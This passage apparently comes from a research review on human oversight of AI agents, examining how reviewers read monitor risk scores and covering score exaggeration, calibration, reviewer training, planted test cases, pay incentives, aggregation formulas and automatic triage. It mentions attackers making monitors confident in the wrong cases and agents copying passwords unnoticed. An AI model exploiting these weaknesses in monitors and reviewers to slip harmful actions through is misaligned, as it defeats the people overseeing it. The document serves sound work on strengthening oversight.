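The most obvious objection is that exaggeration misleads the reviewer, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge. They call their method unsuitable for practical use and present it as a way to show that designers should take human behaviour into account. In AI oversight, the false number could also mislead people other than the reviewer. A reviewer might quote 0.94 in an incident report or use it to persuade a manager to shut down a system, and neither of them would know that one in five such actions is harmless. The company could avoid the deception by explaining the adjustment, but then the adjustment would work only on reviewers who ignored the explanation.

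The benefit may also disappear with experience. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers and assumed that people's behaviour stayed the same, so they couldn't have detected such a change. Agarwal and colleagues raise the same worry about exaggerated scores. Suppose reviewers learn that actions displayed as 0.94 are harmful only 80% of the time, and start to treat 0.94 as 0.80. If they still compress the result, they end up at 0.67, the same score they would have reached if the display had honestly shown 0.80. They would also have learned to distrust the monitor.

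Exaggeration also magnifies the monitor's errors. If only 65% of the actions scored 0.80 are harmful, a reviewer who accepts the original score is off by 15 points, while one who accepts the exaggerated score is off by 29. Consistent with this, exaggeration helped most in the painting and city tasks, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, and less in the sarcasm and income tasks, where it was right 78% of the time. In the fitted model, people were most likely to change their answers when the advice was confident and wrong, because most of them had started with the right answer.

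#### Evidence from logic puzzles

A newer experiment found much less favourable results for miscalibrated confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's help. The AI's advice improved their accuracy by 20% when its confidence scores were well calibrated, but by only 2%, and possibly not at all, when they were miscalibrated. People accepted wrong recommendations shown with high confidence and rejected right ones shown with low confidence.

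This doesn't directly contradict Vodrahalli and colleagues. Their formula made all the advice more confident but kept its ranking by confidence. The mistakes in the puzzle experiment suggest that confidence there was often high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The two results suggest that people cope better with confidence that is too high everywhere than with confidence that is high in the wrong cases. A monitor under attack could easily be confident in the wrong cases, and exaggerating its scores would make the problem worse.

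### Scores that separate right from wrong

No display can add information that the monitor doesn't have. Stretching or shrinking a monitor's confidence scores keeps them in the same order, so it can't improve how well they separate the monitor's right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this separation metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

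They tested its value with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and picked the most common of four colours. Participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. Each person worked with one of five artificial assistants for 100 rounds:

| AI's accuracy | Separation of right from wrong | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
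|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The first four assistants were equally accurate, yet people's final accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.78 as the assistants' confidence became more informative. The fifth assistant was no more accurate than the people it advised, but it helped them as much as the best of the other four because they could tell when to ignore it.

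Participants still missed some of the possible benefit. Someone who followed the fourth assistant whenever it was right and otherwise used their own judgment would be right about 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53 = 84% of the time, assuming their errors were unrelated to the AI's. Participants were right 78% of the time, so a better display could have recovered at most 6 points in this group. The gap between the first and fourth assistants was 11 points. A company with a limited budget may therefore gain more from improving the monitor's estimates of when it is wrong than from redesigning the display.

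### Scores that fit the reviewer's own judgment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, identify a problem that remains even when a score is perfectly calibrated and the reviewer reads it accurately. Calibration holds on average over all actions with a given score, but may fail among those the reviewer already finds suspicious.

Suppose a monitor gives only two scores, 0.4 and 0.6, and reviewers are suspicious of half the actions at each score. The table shows the share of actions that are harmful:

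| | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer already suspicious | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Reviewer not suspicious | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| All actions | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The bottom row shows that the monitor is calibrated. But when the reviewer is suspicious, a higher score means harm is less likely. This could happen if most suspicious actions scored 0.6 involve an odd-looking command that makes the reviewer suspicious and raises the monitor's score but is usually harmless. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to stop suspicious actions scored 0.4 and allow suspicious actions scored 0.6, which no sensible reviewer would do. If the four groups are the same size, this policy gets 75% of decisions right, while a reviewer who always treats a higher score as a worse sign gets at most 70% right.

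Human-aligned calibration rules this out. It requires that the score be calibrated and that harm never become less likely when the score or the reviewer's own suspicion rises and neither falls. A company can achieve this by calibrating the score separately for each level of the reviewer's suspicion, a form of multicalibration. In the example, a suspicious reviewer would see 0.7 instead of the current 0.4, and the higher score would be true rather than exaggerated. However, the reviewer would have to state an opinion before seeing the score, and the company would need enough cases with known outcomes for every combination of opinion and score.

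The evidence that alignment improves decisions is still modest. In a reanalysis of 15,063 answers to the four tasks Vodrahalli and colleagues used, the AI's confidence was almost perfectly aligned with people's own confidence only for the city photographs. That was also the only task where people with advice outperformed the AI alone. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, so alignment may not be the reason.

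*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a larger experiment that kept the task the same. The 703 participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability of red and could change their guess. The researchers varied how well the AI's probability aligned with people's own confidence by biasing which cards they saw. When their first guess was wrong, people in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

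That comparison probably overstates the effect of alignment, because biasing the cards also changed how much people could learn from them. In a cleaner test, the researchers kept the cards of the worst-aligned group and adjusted only the AI's scores. This improved people's final guesses by about 2 points, but the evidence of improvement was weak for people whose first guess had been wrong. The adjustment removed only part of the misalignment, so a better one might improve guesses more.

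Alignment may also make a score easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares the losses a learner accumulates, with and without alignment, while finding the best policy from experience. Without alignment, the learner may have to find the right decision for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. If a reviewer has four levels of suspicion and the AI has twelve possible scores, that is 48 decisions to learn. With perfect alignment, the reviewer needs to learn only one cut-off score for each level of suspicion, or four in all, even if the AI's scores are made finer.

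## Training, feedback and incentives for reviewers

A company could teach its reviewers to read the risk score better instead of changing the score on the screen. People learn this quickly when they find out the right answer after every case, but reviewers seldom find out. Short courses in probability can make forecasts more accurate, but mostly by reducing random error, not by making people more willing to use extreme numbers. Paying people for accuracy has had little effect.

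### Learning to correct a score by experience

Li and Steyvers tested this in their experiment with coloured dots. Each participant judged whether 50 of the AI's answers were right and learned the truth after every one. The AI was right half the time, and participants had to work out for themselves what its confidence meant. It came in four versions:

| AI's confidence | Typical value when right | Typical value when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 | Participants' accuracy, last 10 |
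|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to allow for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. With the overconfident AI, they started out taking a confidence of 50% to mean about 65% and ended up taking it to mean about 13%. That was the right direction, since this AI was nearly always wrong when it gave 50%. (It also suggests that reviewers would learn to see through exaggerated scores.)

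Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. Their fitted slope was close to zero, so they had stopped using the AI's confidence but hadn't learned to reverse it. Reviewers might have the same trouble with a monitor that an attacker has made confident in the wrong cases.

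The standard version is the most relevant to compression because people had to treat the scores as much stronger evidence than they appeared to be. The average log odds for right and wrong answers were 2 units apart, and the variance around each average was 0.25, so the correct slope was 2/0.25 = 8. Participants' slopes rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. The correct reading of a 70% confidence score was over 99%, but participants read it as roughly 75% at first and 93% at the end.

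People can therefore learn to read a score as more extreme than the number shown, so compression is not a fixed habit. After 50 rounds, participants still adjusted far too little, although careless answers may explain part of the shortfall. The task was also far simpler than review, because participants had only one number to interpret, had no record to read and learned the answer immediately.

### Learning to give better probabilities

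Feedback seems to help less with people's own probability estimates. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites earlier studies in which neither learning the outcomes nor rewards for accurate probabilities improved calibration. One likely reason is that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. If a reviewer gives an action a 0.8 probability of being harmful and it turns out to be harmful, that outcome is also consistent with 0.6 or 0.95.

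The experiment tested another kind of training on 300 novices, who estimated the probability that a white blood cell was of a type that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 images with the correct answer shown after each one, then 100 with an AI's prediction shown after each one, and then new images without help. The AI was 94% accurate. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too far from 0 and 1 for such an accurate model. Another saw calibrated probabilities, most of them near 0 or 1, and a third saw only the predicted cell type.

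Only the group with the cautious AI became better calibrated. The fitted line implies that when these participants said 95%, they were right about 70% of the time at the start and about 83% by the end. They had become generally less certain, but had not improved more than the other groups at telling the cells apart.

This training worked by moving people toward the middle, which was right for novices whose answers were too extreme but would be wrong for reviewers who compress scores. The calibrated display left its group as extreme as before. No group in the experiment started out too moderate, so we can't tell whether the display would help people who did.

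### A short course in probability

The best-known training comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to a 45-minute course at the start of the year (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The course taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to avoid errors such as overconfidence and base-rate neglect.

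The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecasts and what happened. On their scale, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question gives 0.5. In the first year, people working alone scored 0.44 without training and 0.40 with it on forecasts from a question's first week. On forecasts from a question's last week, they scored 0.31 without training and 0.29 with it. The gains were small, but the training took less than an hour and the gains lasted for months.

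Mellers and colleagues report that training improved calibration, which could mean forecasts became either more extreme or less extreme. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) looked at where the improvement came from, using forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. They separated error into bias (a general tendency to put the chance of change too high or too low), missing information, and noise (random variation).

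Among people working alone, training lowered the estimated noise from 0.91 to 0.70. Bias hardly changed (0.46 to 0.45), and information stayed at 0.34. The reduction in noise improved the Brier score by 6.2%, and the reduction in bias improved it by only 0.8%.

The model has no separate term for compression, but its fitted values imply that the spread of trained forecasts was about 9% smaller on the model's scale, because noise spreads forecasts out and training reduced it. Training therefore reduced error and, if anything, made forecasts slightly less extreme.

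Other results on training are mixed. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), people who took a 30-minute course were 0.56 standard deviations more accurate than people who read popular articles about forecasting. But *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 trained and 199 untrained newcomers from later seasons of the tournament and found no reliable improvement in accuracy.

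A course for reviewers would need different content, since warnings about overconfidence could make compression worse. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training helped partly by teaching people to distinguish probabilities more finely, for example by showing that 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 and 0.95 means 19 to 1. Teaching reviewers to convert scores into odds would take a few minutes and might help especially with high scores.

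### Why review work teaches so little

A reviewer who reads 0.98 as 0.875 expects about six harmless actions in every 50 with that score, when only one is harmless. Fifty known outcomes could therefore correct the mistake, but reviewers may wait a long time for them. Harmful actions are rare, and their effects can appear late. If an agent copies a password, no one may use it for months, and until then the reviewer who allowed the action appears to have been right.

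Feedback is worse for stopped actions, because reviewers never see what those actions would have done. Bail courts have the same selective-labels problem. The radiologists in the hospital study, who rejected fewer of the AI's flags over time, at least saw some of their patients again.

Companies can fill some of the gap with audits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people investigate flagged cases to estimate false alarms and check a sample of unflagged ones to estimate misses. An audit provides a careful second opinion rather than an outcome, but that opinion arrives sooner and covers stopped actions too. The work also warns that a monitor can change which cases reach people while its interface stays the same, so what reviewers learned last quarter may no longer hold.

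### Planted test cases

A company can also create feedback by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Pistillo and colleagues propose placing deliberate flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. They point to two precedents. US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto live X-ray images of baggage, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. At airports the method also gives screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

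Planted cases help people find rare targets, but mainly targets of the same kind as those planted. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 81 students searched for two rare letters, and the researchers added displays in which one letter appeared four times as often as the other. Detection of the more commonly planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. When students received no feedback on the planted displays, their detection of the less common letter did not improve. By analogy, planting dozens of cases of file deletion might not help a reviewer notice a stolen password.

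The improvement seems to come mostly from making targets feel more common, which can also cause false alarms. In Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), students looked for simulated tumours. Planted cases raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%, and the students knew why the researchers had added them. Compared with having two people read every image, planting cases increased both correct detections and false alarms but didn't clearly improve the ability to tell tumours from other shapes. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. More false alarms might still be acceptable to a company that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a needless stop.

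#### What planting does to the base rate

Suppose a reviewer sees 50 flagged actions a week, of which five are harmful, and the company adds ten harmful ones. The share of harmful cases rises from 10% to 25%. If the reviewer compresses scores toward that share with β = 0.5, they will now read a score of 0.98 as 0.80 instead of 0.70. Their β hasn't changed, although they seem to have learned to take strong warnings more seriously. They also now read a score of 0.02 as 0.08 instead of 0.05, which is further from the truth.

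Planting only harmful cases also makes the monitor's scores miscalibrated. If 20 real actions have a score of 0.5 and ten of them are harmful, adding ten harmful planted cases with the same score makes 20 out of 30 harmful. A reviewer who learns from feedback will correctly conclude that a score of 0.5 now means a 67% chance of harm, and will apply that to real cases. To avoid this, the company has to plant harmless cases too, so that half of the planted cases scored 0.5 are harmful, and nine in ten of those scored 0.9. The overall base rate can still change, because the company chooses how many cases to plant at each score.

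#### How many cases a slope needs

The number of cases needed to estimate a reviewer's β depends on how much the readings vary at random and how widely the scores range. If σ is the typical random error in log odds, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores in log odds, and *m* is the acceptable margin of error, then

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{m\,s}\right)^2$$

A margin of 0.25 is enough to tell a slope of 0.5 from a slope of 1. For scores spaced evenly in log odds, the formula gives:

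| Range of scores | Random error (σ) | Cases for a margin of 0.25 | Cases for a margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.98 | 1 | 12 | 80 |
| 0.02 to 0.98 | 2 | 50 | 300 |
| 0.70 to 0.98 | 1 | 80 | 500 |
| 0.70 to 0.98 | 2 | 320 | 2,000 |

Testing reviewers only on the scores they normally see is therefore very inefficient. Planting 320 cases at ten a week would take more than seven months, and the monitor might well have changed by then. The score-only questions from the proposed experiment are a better way to measure β because they cover the whole range of scores in one sitting.

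Planted cases with full records are more useful for checking whether a reviewer's final probabilities match the outcomes. This takes more cases because each outcome is only a yes or a no. If the reviewer's answers are spread evenly in log odds between 0.02 and 0.98 and are roughly right, estimating the calibration slope to within 0.25 takes about 200 cases. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* similarly reports that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more.

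Estimating a simple detection rate takes fewer cases. With 50 planted harmful cases, a miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the true miss rate is probably higher than the measured rate.

### Paying for accuracy

If reviewers discount scores because they aren't trying hard enough, paying them for accuracy might help. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked crowdworkers to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Some received fixed pay. Others started with a potential bonus and lost part of it for each mistake. They lost 80 cents from $2 on the high-stakes reviews and 10 cents from $1 on the low-stakes ones. The analysis included 85 people.

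People on performance pay changed their answers after seeing the AI's prediction 16.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for people on fixed pay. When the stakes were high, they were more likely than people on fixed pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, and not reliably worse at resisting it when it was wrong. When the stakes were low, they resisted bad advice less often than people on fixed pay. But the differences were very small, and overall accuracy was 49% with performance pay and 48% without it, about the same as guessing. The researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time, so there was little to gain from its advice. The AI also gave no probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether money changes how people read a score.

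In the radiology experiment, where the AI gave probabilities, payments for accuracy had no significant effect. Radiologists may already have been trying their best, and a bonus doesn't teach anyone how to weigh an AI's evidence. Bonuses also didn't eliminate the fact-checkers' overconfidence. Training did help the tournament forecasters, whose pay didn't depend on their accuracy, though public rankings gave them another reason to try.

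The usual way of paying people for accurate probabilities also gives them little reason to correct compression. In the blood-cell experiment, the chance of winning a $4 bonus was 1 minus the average squared error. Someone who always reports 0.875 when the correct probability is 0.98 lowers their chance by (0.98 − 0.875)² = 0.011, which is worth about four cents. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened, is stricter near the ends of the scale. It penalises this error more than three times as heavily as reporting 0.395 when the correct probability is 0.5, while the squared-error rule penalises both equally.

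Bonuses for decisions need similar care. Reviewers who earn bonuses only for catching planted cases will earn the most by stopping everything. If a company considers a miss 50 times as bad as a needless stop, its penalties should have the same ratio, such as $5 for a miss and 10 cents for a needless stop.

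## Rules for combining reviewers with the score

A company can also leave the screen and its reviewers as they are and apply a rule to their answers. The rule might push one reviewer's probabilities toward 0 or 1 (extremizing), combine them with the monitor's score, or average several reviewers' probabilities. Another option is to decide clear cases automatically, before a reviewer sees them. This has the best experimental support, but the experiment was in fact-checking, where both kinds of mistake counted equally. The other rules require a lot of data on the reviewers, and extremizing can make the results worse when the reviewers have all seen the same score.

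### Recalibrating one reviewer

To recalibrate a reviewer, a company needs their stated probabilities for a set of past actions and the truth about each action, perhaps from audits or planted test cases. It fits a line to these data in log odds and puts every new answer through it:

$$\text{logit(corrected)} = a + b\,\text{logit(answer)}$$

For a reviewer with β = 0.5, a pivot of 0.5 and no random error, the fit gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, which turn an answer of 0.875 back into 0.98. Inflating the score before display has the same effect, but it shows the reviewer a false number.

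A quicker method is to measure β with score-only questions and use 1/β as the multiplier, but random error makes that multiplier too large. Suppose the correct log odds vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and a reviewer halves them and then adds a random error that is typically 1 unit. Multiplying the reviewer's log odds by 1/β turns an answer of 0.875 into 0.98, yet only about 81% of the actions with that answer are harmful, because random error raised many of the reviewer's high answers. The right multiplier is about 0.75, so the company should make this reviewer's answers less extreme, even though the reviewer compresses scores. Fitting the line to outcomes gives the right multiplier without having to separate compression from error.

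The fit needs about 200 known outcomes per reviewer, and it can go out of date. If the monitor changes and the queue fills with borderline cases, random error will account for more of the variation in the reviewer's answers, and the old multiplier will be too large.

Recalibration also can't repair an answer that gives the wrong weight to the monitor. In the earlier example with the radiologists' weights, a reviewer who leaned against a score of 0.95 ended up at 0.505, when the correct answer was 0.89. Doubling the log odds of 0.505 only raises it to 0.51. To do better, the company needs to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the score.

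### Asking for a judgment before showing the score

In this procedure, the reviewer reads the record without the score and enters a probability. Software then combines the two numbers:

$$\text{logit(combined)} = a + b\,\text{logit(score)} + c\,\text{logit(reviewer)}$$

The company estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from past cases with known outcomes. If the monitor and the reviewer were both calibrated and had independent evidence, *b* and *c* would be 1, and *a* would be minus the log odds of the base rate. This subtracts the base rate once because both probabilities already include it. For example, suppose 10% of the actions in the queue are harmful, and the monitor gives one action a 0.80 probability of being harmful while the reviewer gives it 0.50. The combined odds are 4 × 1 × 9 = 36 to 1, a probability of 0.97. The reviewer's 0.50 counts as evidence of harm because it is well above the 10%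 base rate.

If the same odd command raised both the reviewer's estimate and the monitor's score, 0.97 is too high. Fitted weights account for the average overlap in their evidence, which the radiologists and the Danish doctors mostly ignored. But the weights will still be wrong for actions where the overlap is unusually large or small.

The radiology experiment suggests that the procedure is workable. One group of radiologists judged each patient without the AI and then again with it, and Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality. However, even the best combination would have been only slightly more accurate than the AI alone.

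In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a more flexible rule to the AI's score and the answers people gave after seeing it. The rule was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the people. That difference implies that at least 7.7% of the people's wrong classifications came from mistakes in combining evidence.

Reviewers may also change their answers once they know how the company uses them. If their weight is 0.5, a reviewer whose real estimate is 0.70 can enter 0.84 to make that opinion count in full. This risk is part of why Agarwal and colleagues avoided designs that ask people for their opinion first. The company could refit the weights, but reviewers could then exaggerate more.

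Even when the score is hidden, reviewers whose queue contains only flagged actions know that the monitor flagged every action they see. Mixing in some unflagged actions would make their opinions more independent, but it would also take up review time with actions that are nearly all harmless.

### Averaging several reviewers

When several people judge the same action, the company can average their log odds and then extremize the result by multiplying it by a factor *d*:

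$$\text{logit(combined)} = d \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{logit}(p_i)$$

If three reviewers each give an action 0.80, their average is also 0.80. Applying a factor of 2 to that average squares the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, which raises the probability to 0.94.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why it can make sense to move a combined forecast further from 0.5 than the average. One reason is that random error pulls an average of probabilities toward 0.5. This doesn't affect the median and arguably doesn't affect an average of log odds, so the formula above mostly avoids the problem before any extremizing. The other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the available evidence and sensibly gives a less extreme forecast because of it. If three people with different evidence each arrive at 0.80,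 someone with all their evidence could be much more confident, but averaging their log odds would still give 0.80.

A company still has to choose the factor. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) estimate it from past forecasts in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, choosing the value that makes the known outcomes most likely. Because the method estimates only one number, it can fit little of the noise in the data. It did better than several widely used ways of combining forecasts when tested on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. The best factor for those events was between about 1.2 and 3.9, a range that would turn three answers of 0.80 into a combined forecast anywhere from 0.83 to 0.996.

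#### The direction of the push

Extremizing usually means moving a probability away from 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) that it should move away from the base rate instead. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% chance of rain is a more extreme forecast than 30%, although it is closer to 50%. Each forecaster's probability already includes the base rate, so averaging them leaves the result too close to the base rate.

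The choice between 0.5 and the base rate matters a lot when harm is rare. Suppose 10% of the actions in a queue are harmful and three reviewers each give one action 0.30, which means they all consider it unusually dangerous. With a factor of 2, moving their combined estimate away from 0.5 lowers it to 0.16, while moving it away from the base rate raises it to 0.62.

#### When everyone saw the same score

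If three reviewers all see a score of 0.80 and find no other evidence in the record, they will all correctly answer 0.80. A company that extremizes their average to 0.94 counts the monitor's evidence more than once.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate the problem with two coins, one fair and one with two heads. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it come up heads. Each should say there is a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. The combined probability is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how much to extremize.

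Lichtendahl and colleagues likewise find that shared information reduces the need to extremize, and that the best combined forecast can even be less extreme than the average. In their model, the person combining the forecasts doesn't know what the shared information was. A company does know the monitor's score, so it can treat the score as the starting point and count only what each reviewer added:

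$$\text{logit(combined)} = \text{logit(score)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\text{logit}(p_i) - \text{logit(score)}\right]$$

This formula is correct if the score is calibrated, reviewers use it properly and each of them finds independent evidence. If they all notice the same thing, their plain average is correct. With a score of 0.80 and three reviewers who agree, the results are:

| Each reviewer's answer | Extremized with a factor of 2 | Correct if they noticed the same thing | Correct if each found something different |
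|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the top row, all three reviewers found a reason to rate the action as safer than the monitor did. Extremizing their answers makes the action look more dangerous than either the reviewers or the monitor rated it. Reviewers who read the same record will probably notice many of the same things, so the right answer will often be close to the plain average.

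Averaging is still useful, mainly because it reduces random error. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improved geopolitical forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. But averaging wouldn't correct compression that all the reviewers share.

The company might also want to give better reviewers more weight, but it would first have to identify them. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, note that identifying them takes many more test questions when experts give probabilities than when they estimate quantities such as the price of oil. They instead tried weighting people by indirect signs of skill, such as how much they engaged with the task and how willing they were to change their minds. Most of these methods beat a simple average or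 median, though most performed similarly to one another.

### Deciding clear cases automatically

A company can keep some cases away from reviewers instead of correcting their answers. In the fact-checking experiment, people were more accurate than the AI only when its score was between 0.33 and 0.69. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the AI decide every statement outside that range and sent the rest to people, who could see the score.

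They chose this rule using data from one set of participants and tested it on 2,000 new ones. The table also includes their projection for GPT-5.6 Sol (a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026) with web search.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the score | 72.3% | 83.0% (projection) |
| AI decides clear cases, people the rest | 74.9% | 86.7% (projection) |
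| Share of statements sent to people | about 45% | 13.9% (projection) |

With GPT-4o, the rule was right 2.6 percentage points more often than people who decided every case, and 1.6 points more often than the AI alone. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The researchers had predicted 75.1% accuracy before the test, so the accuracy curve was a good guide. The rule also cut the average time people spent on each statement from about 45 seconds, when they judged all of them, to about 20 seconds, counting automatic decisions as taking no time.

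This rule limits the effect of compression because reviewers never have to interpret a very high or very low score. The scores left to them are near the middle, where compression toward 0.5 changes little. Even at the top of that range, a reviewer with β = 0.5 would read 0.69 as 0.60.

People got most of the benefit without seeing the score. In another version of the rule, the AI decided a slightly wider range of cases, and participants knew only that 57% of the statements sent to them were true. Accuracy was 74.7%, and the difference from 74.9% could easily be due to chance. The elaborate rule that combined people's answers with the score reached 75.3%, so collecting and weighting everyone's probabilities would have added little.

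Agarwal and colleagues found something similar in the radiology study. They calculated who should diagnose each patient, based on accuracy and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, not a radiologist with the AI's prediction. If radiologists had correctly combined the prediction with their own evidence, many more patients would have gone to radiologists with AI help.

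#### What the projection assumes

The 86.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol is its measured accuracy on 5,000 of the statements. No participants saw its scores, so the other figures in that column are estimates. The researchers took the accuracy curve they had measured with GPT-4o in 2024 and applied it to the new model's scores. This assumes that people would respond the same way to a calibrated score of 0.9 from either model, and that the statements with uncertain scores from the better model are as hard for people as those with uncertain scores from GPT-4o.

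Errors in the database also affect these figures. The researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that 12 had a wrong or ambiguous label. The model's real accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%.

If the projection is right, combining people's judgment with that of the better model improves accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of the statements that would still go to people have scores near the edges of the range, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. If average accuracy were all that mattered, the case for keeping people involved would become weak as the AI improves. But a company that oversees agents also has to consider how bad each mistake would be and whether the monitor's scores are still reliable.

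### Applying the rule to AI agents

#### Unequal costs

The range of 0.33 to 0.69 treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. For an AI agent, *M* and *S* are again the costs of a miss and a needless stop. Let $r_m$ be the share of harmful actions that a reviewer would allow and $r_f$ the share of harmless ones that the reviewer would stop. Ignoring the cost of the reviewer's time, sending an action with probability of harm *p* to a person is better than either automatic decision when

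$$\frac{r_f}{1-r_m}\times\frac{S}{M} \;<\; \frac{p}{1-p} \;<\; \frac{1-r_f}{r_m}\times\frac{S}{M}$$

Below this range, the company should allow the action automatically, and above it, stop the action automatically. For a reviewer who misses 20% of harmful actions and needlessly stops 10% of harmless ones, whatever the score, the ranges are:

| Cost of a miss relative to a needless stop | Scores to send to a person |
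|---|---|
| 50 times | 0.0025 to 0.083 |
| Equal | 0.11 to 0.82 |
| One-ninth | 0.53 to 0.98 |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, people should review actions with quite low scores, and software should stop everything above 0.083. A company that instead sends reviewers every action scored 0.7 or higher and lets the rest run asks people about actions it should stop automatically, and allows many that someone should check.

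The new range could easily contain more actions than anyone could read. Review is most valuable near the decision threshold of 0.0196, where the two automatic choices have the same expected loss, so a team with limited time should start there.

Moving the range down the scale also brings compression back. A reviewer who compresses toward 0.5 with β = 0.5 would read even the lowest score in the range, 0.0025, as 0.048, which is above the threshold. The reviewer would therefore start out inclined to stop every action in the queue. The company could withhold the scores, as in the fact-checking test, and tell reviewers only what share of these actions are harmful. But reviewers could compress that share too, so it might be safer to collect their judgments first and have software combine them with the scores.

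Agarwal and colleagues note that their method also works for goals other than accuracy, as long as the company can observe the outcomes. The company could measure the average loss from reviewers' decisions at each score and use those averages to set the range. The miss and false alarm rates in the example are invented, and real ones would probably change with the score.

#### New kinds of behaviour

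Automatic decisions are reliable only if the scores are accurate. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate an AI when the data change slowly. However, an agent's behaviour can change suddenly when a company installs a new model, and an attacker may look for harmful actions that the monitor scores as safe. The old calibration data would not include the new model's behaviour or the attacker's actions.

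Checking a random sample of the allowed actions helps, but the sample has to be large. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.25% of the allowed actions are harmful, a company would have to check about 1,200 and find no harm in any, even if its checkers never missed anything. The overall rate could also be low while one type of action is often harmful. If a new type makes up 1% of the allowed actions and a tenth of that type is harmful, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The company would do better to have people review a large share of any unfamiliar type of action, whatever the monitor's score, until it has enough outcomes to recalibrate.

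#### Allowing and stopping

In fact-checking, automatically calling a statement true is no riskier than calling it false. Automatically allowing an agent's action is riskier than blocking it, because the action takes effect. If the monitor is wrong, nobody reviews the action before it does harm, and perhaps nobody does afterwards. A blocked action can be held until a person has examined it. If the action was legitimate, the agent's user will often notice the delay and complain, which also gives the company some information about false alarms.

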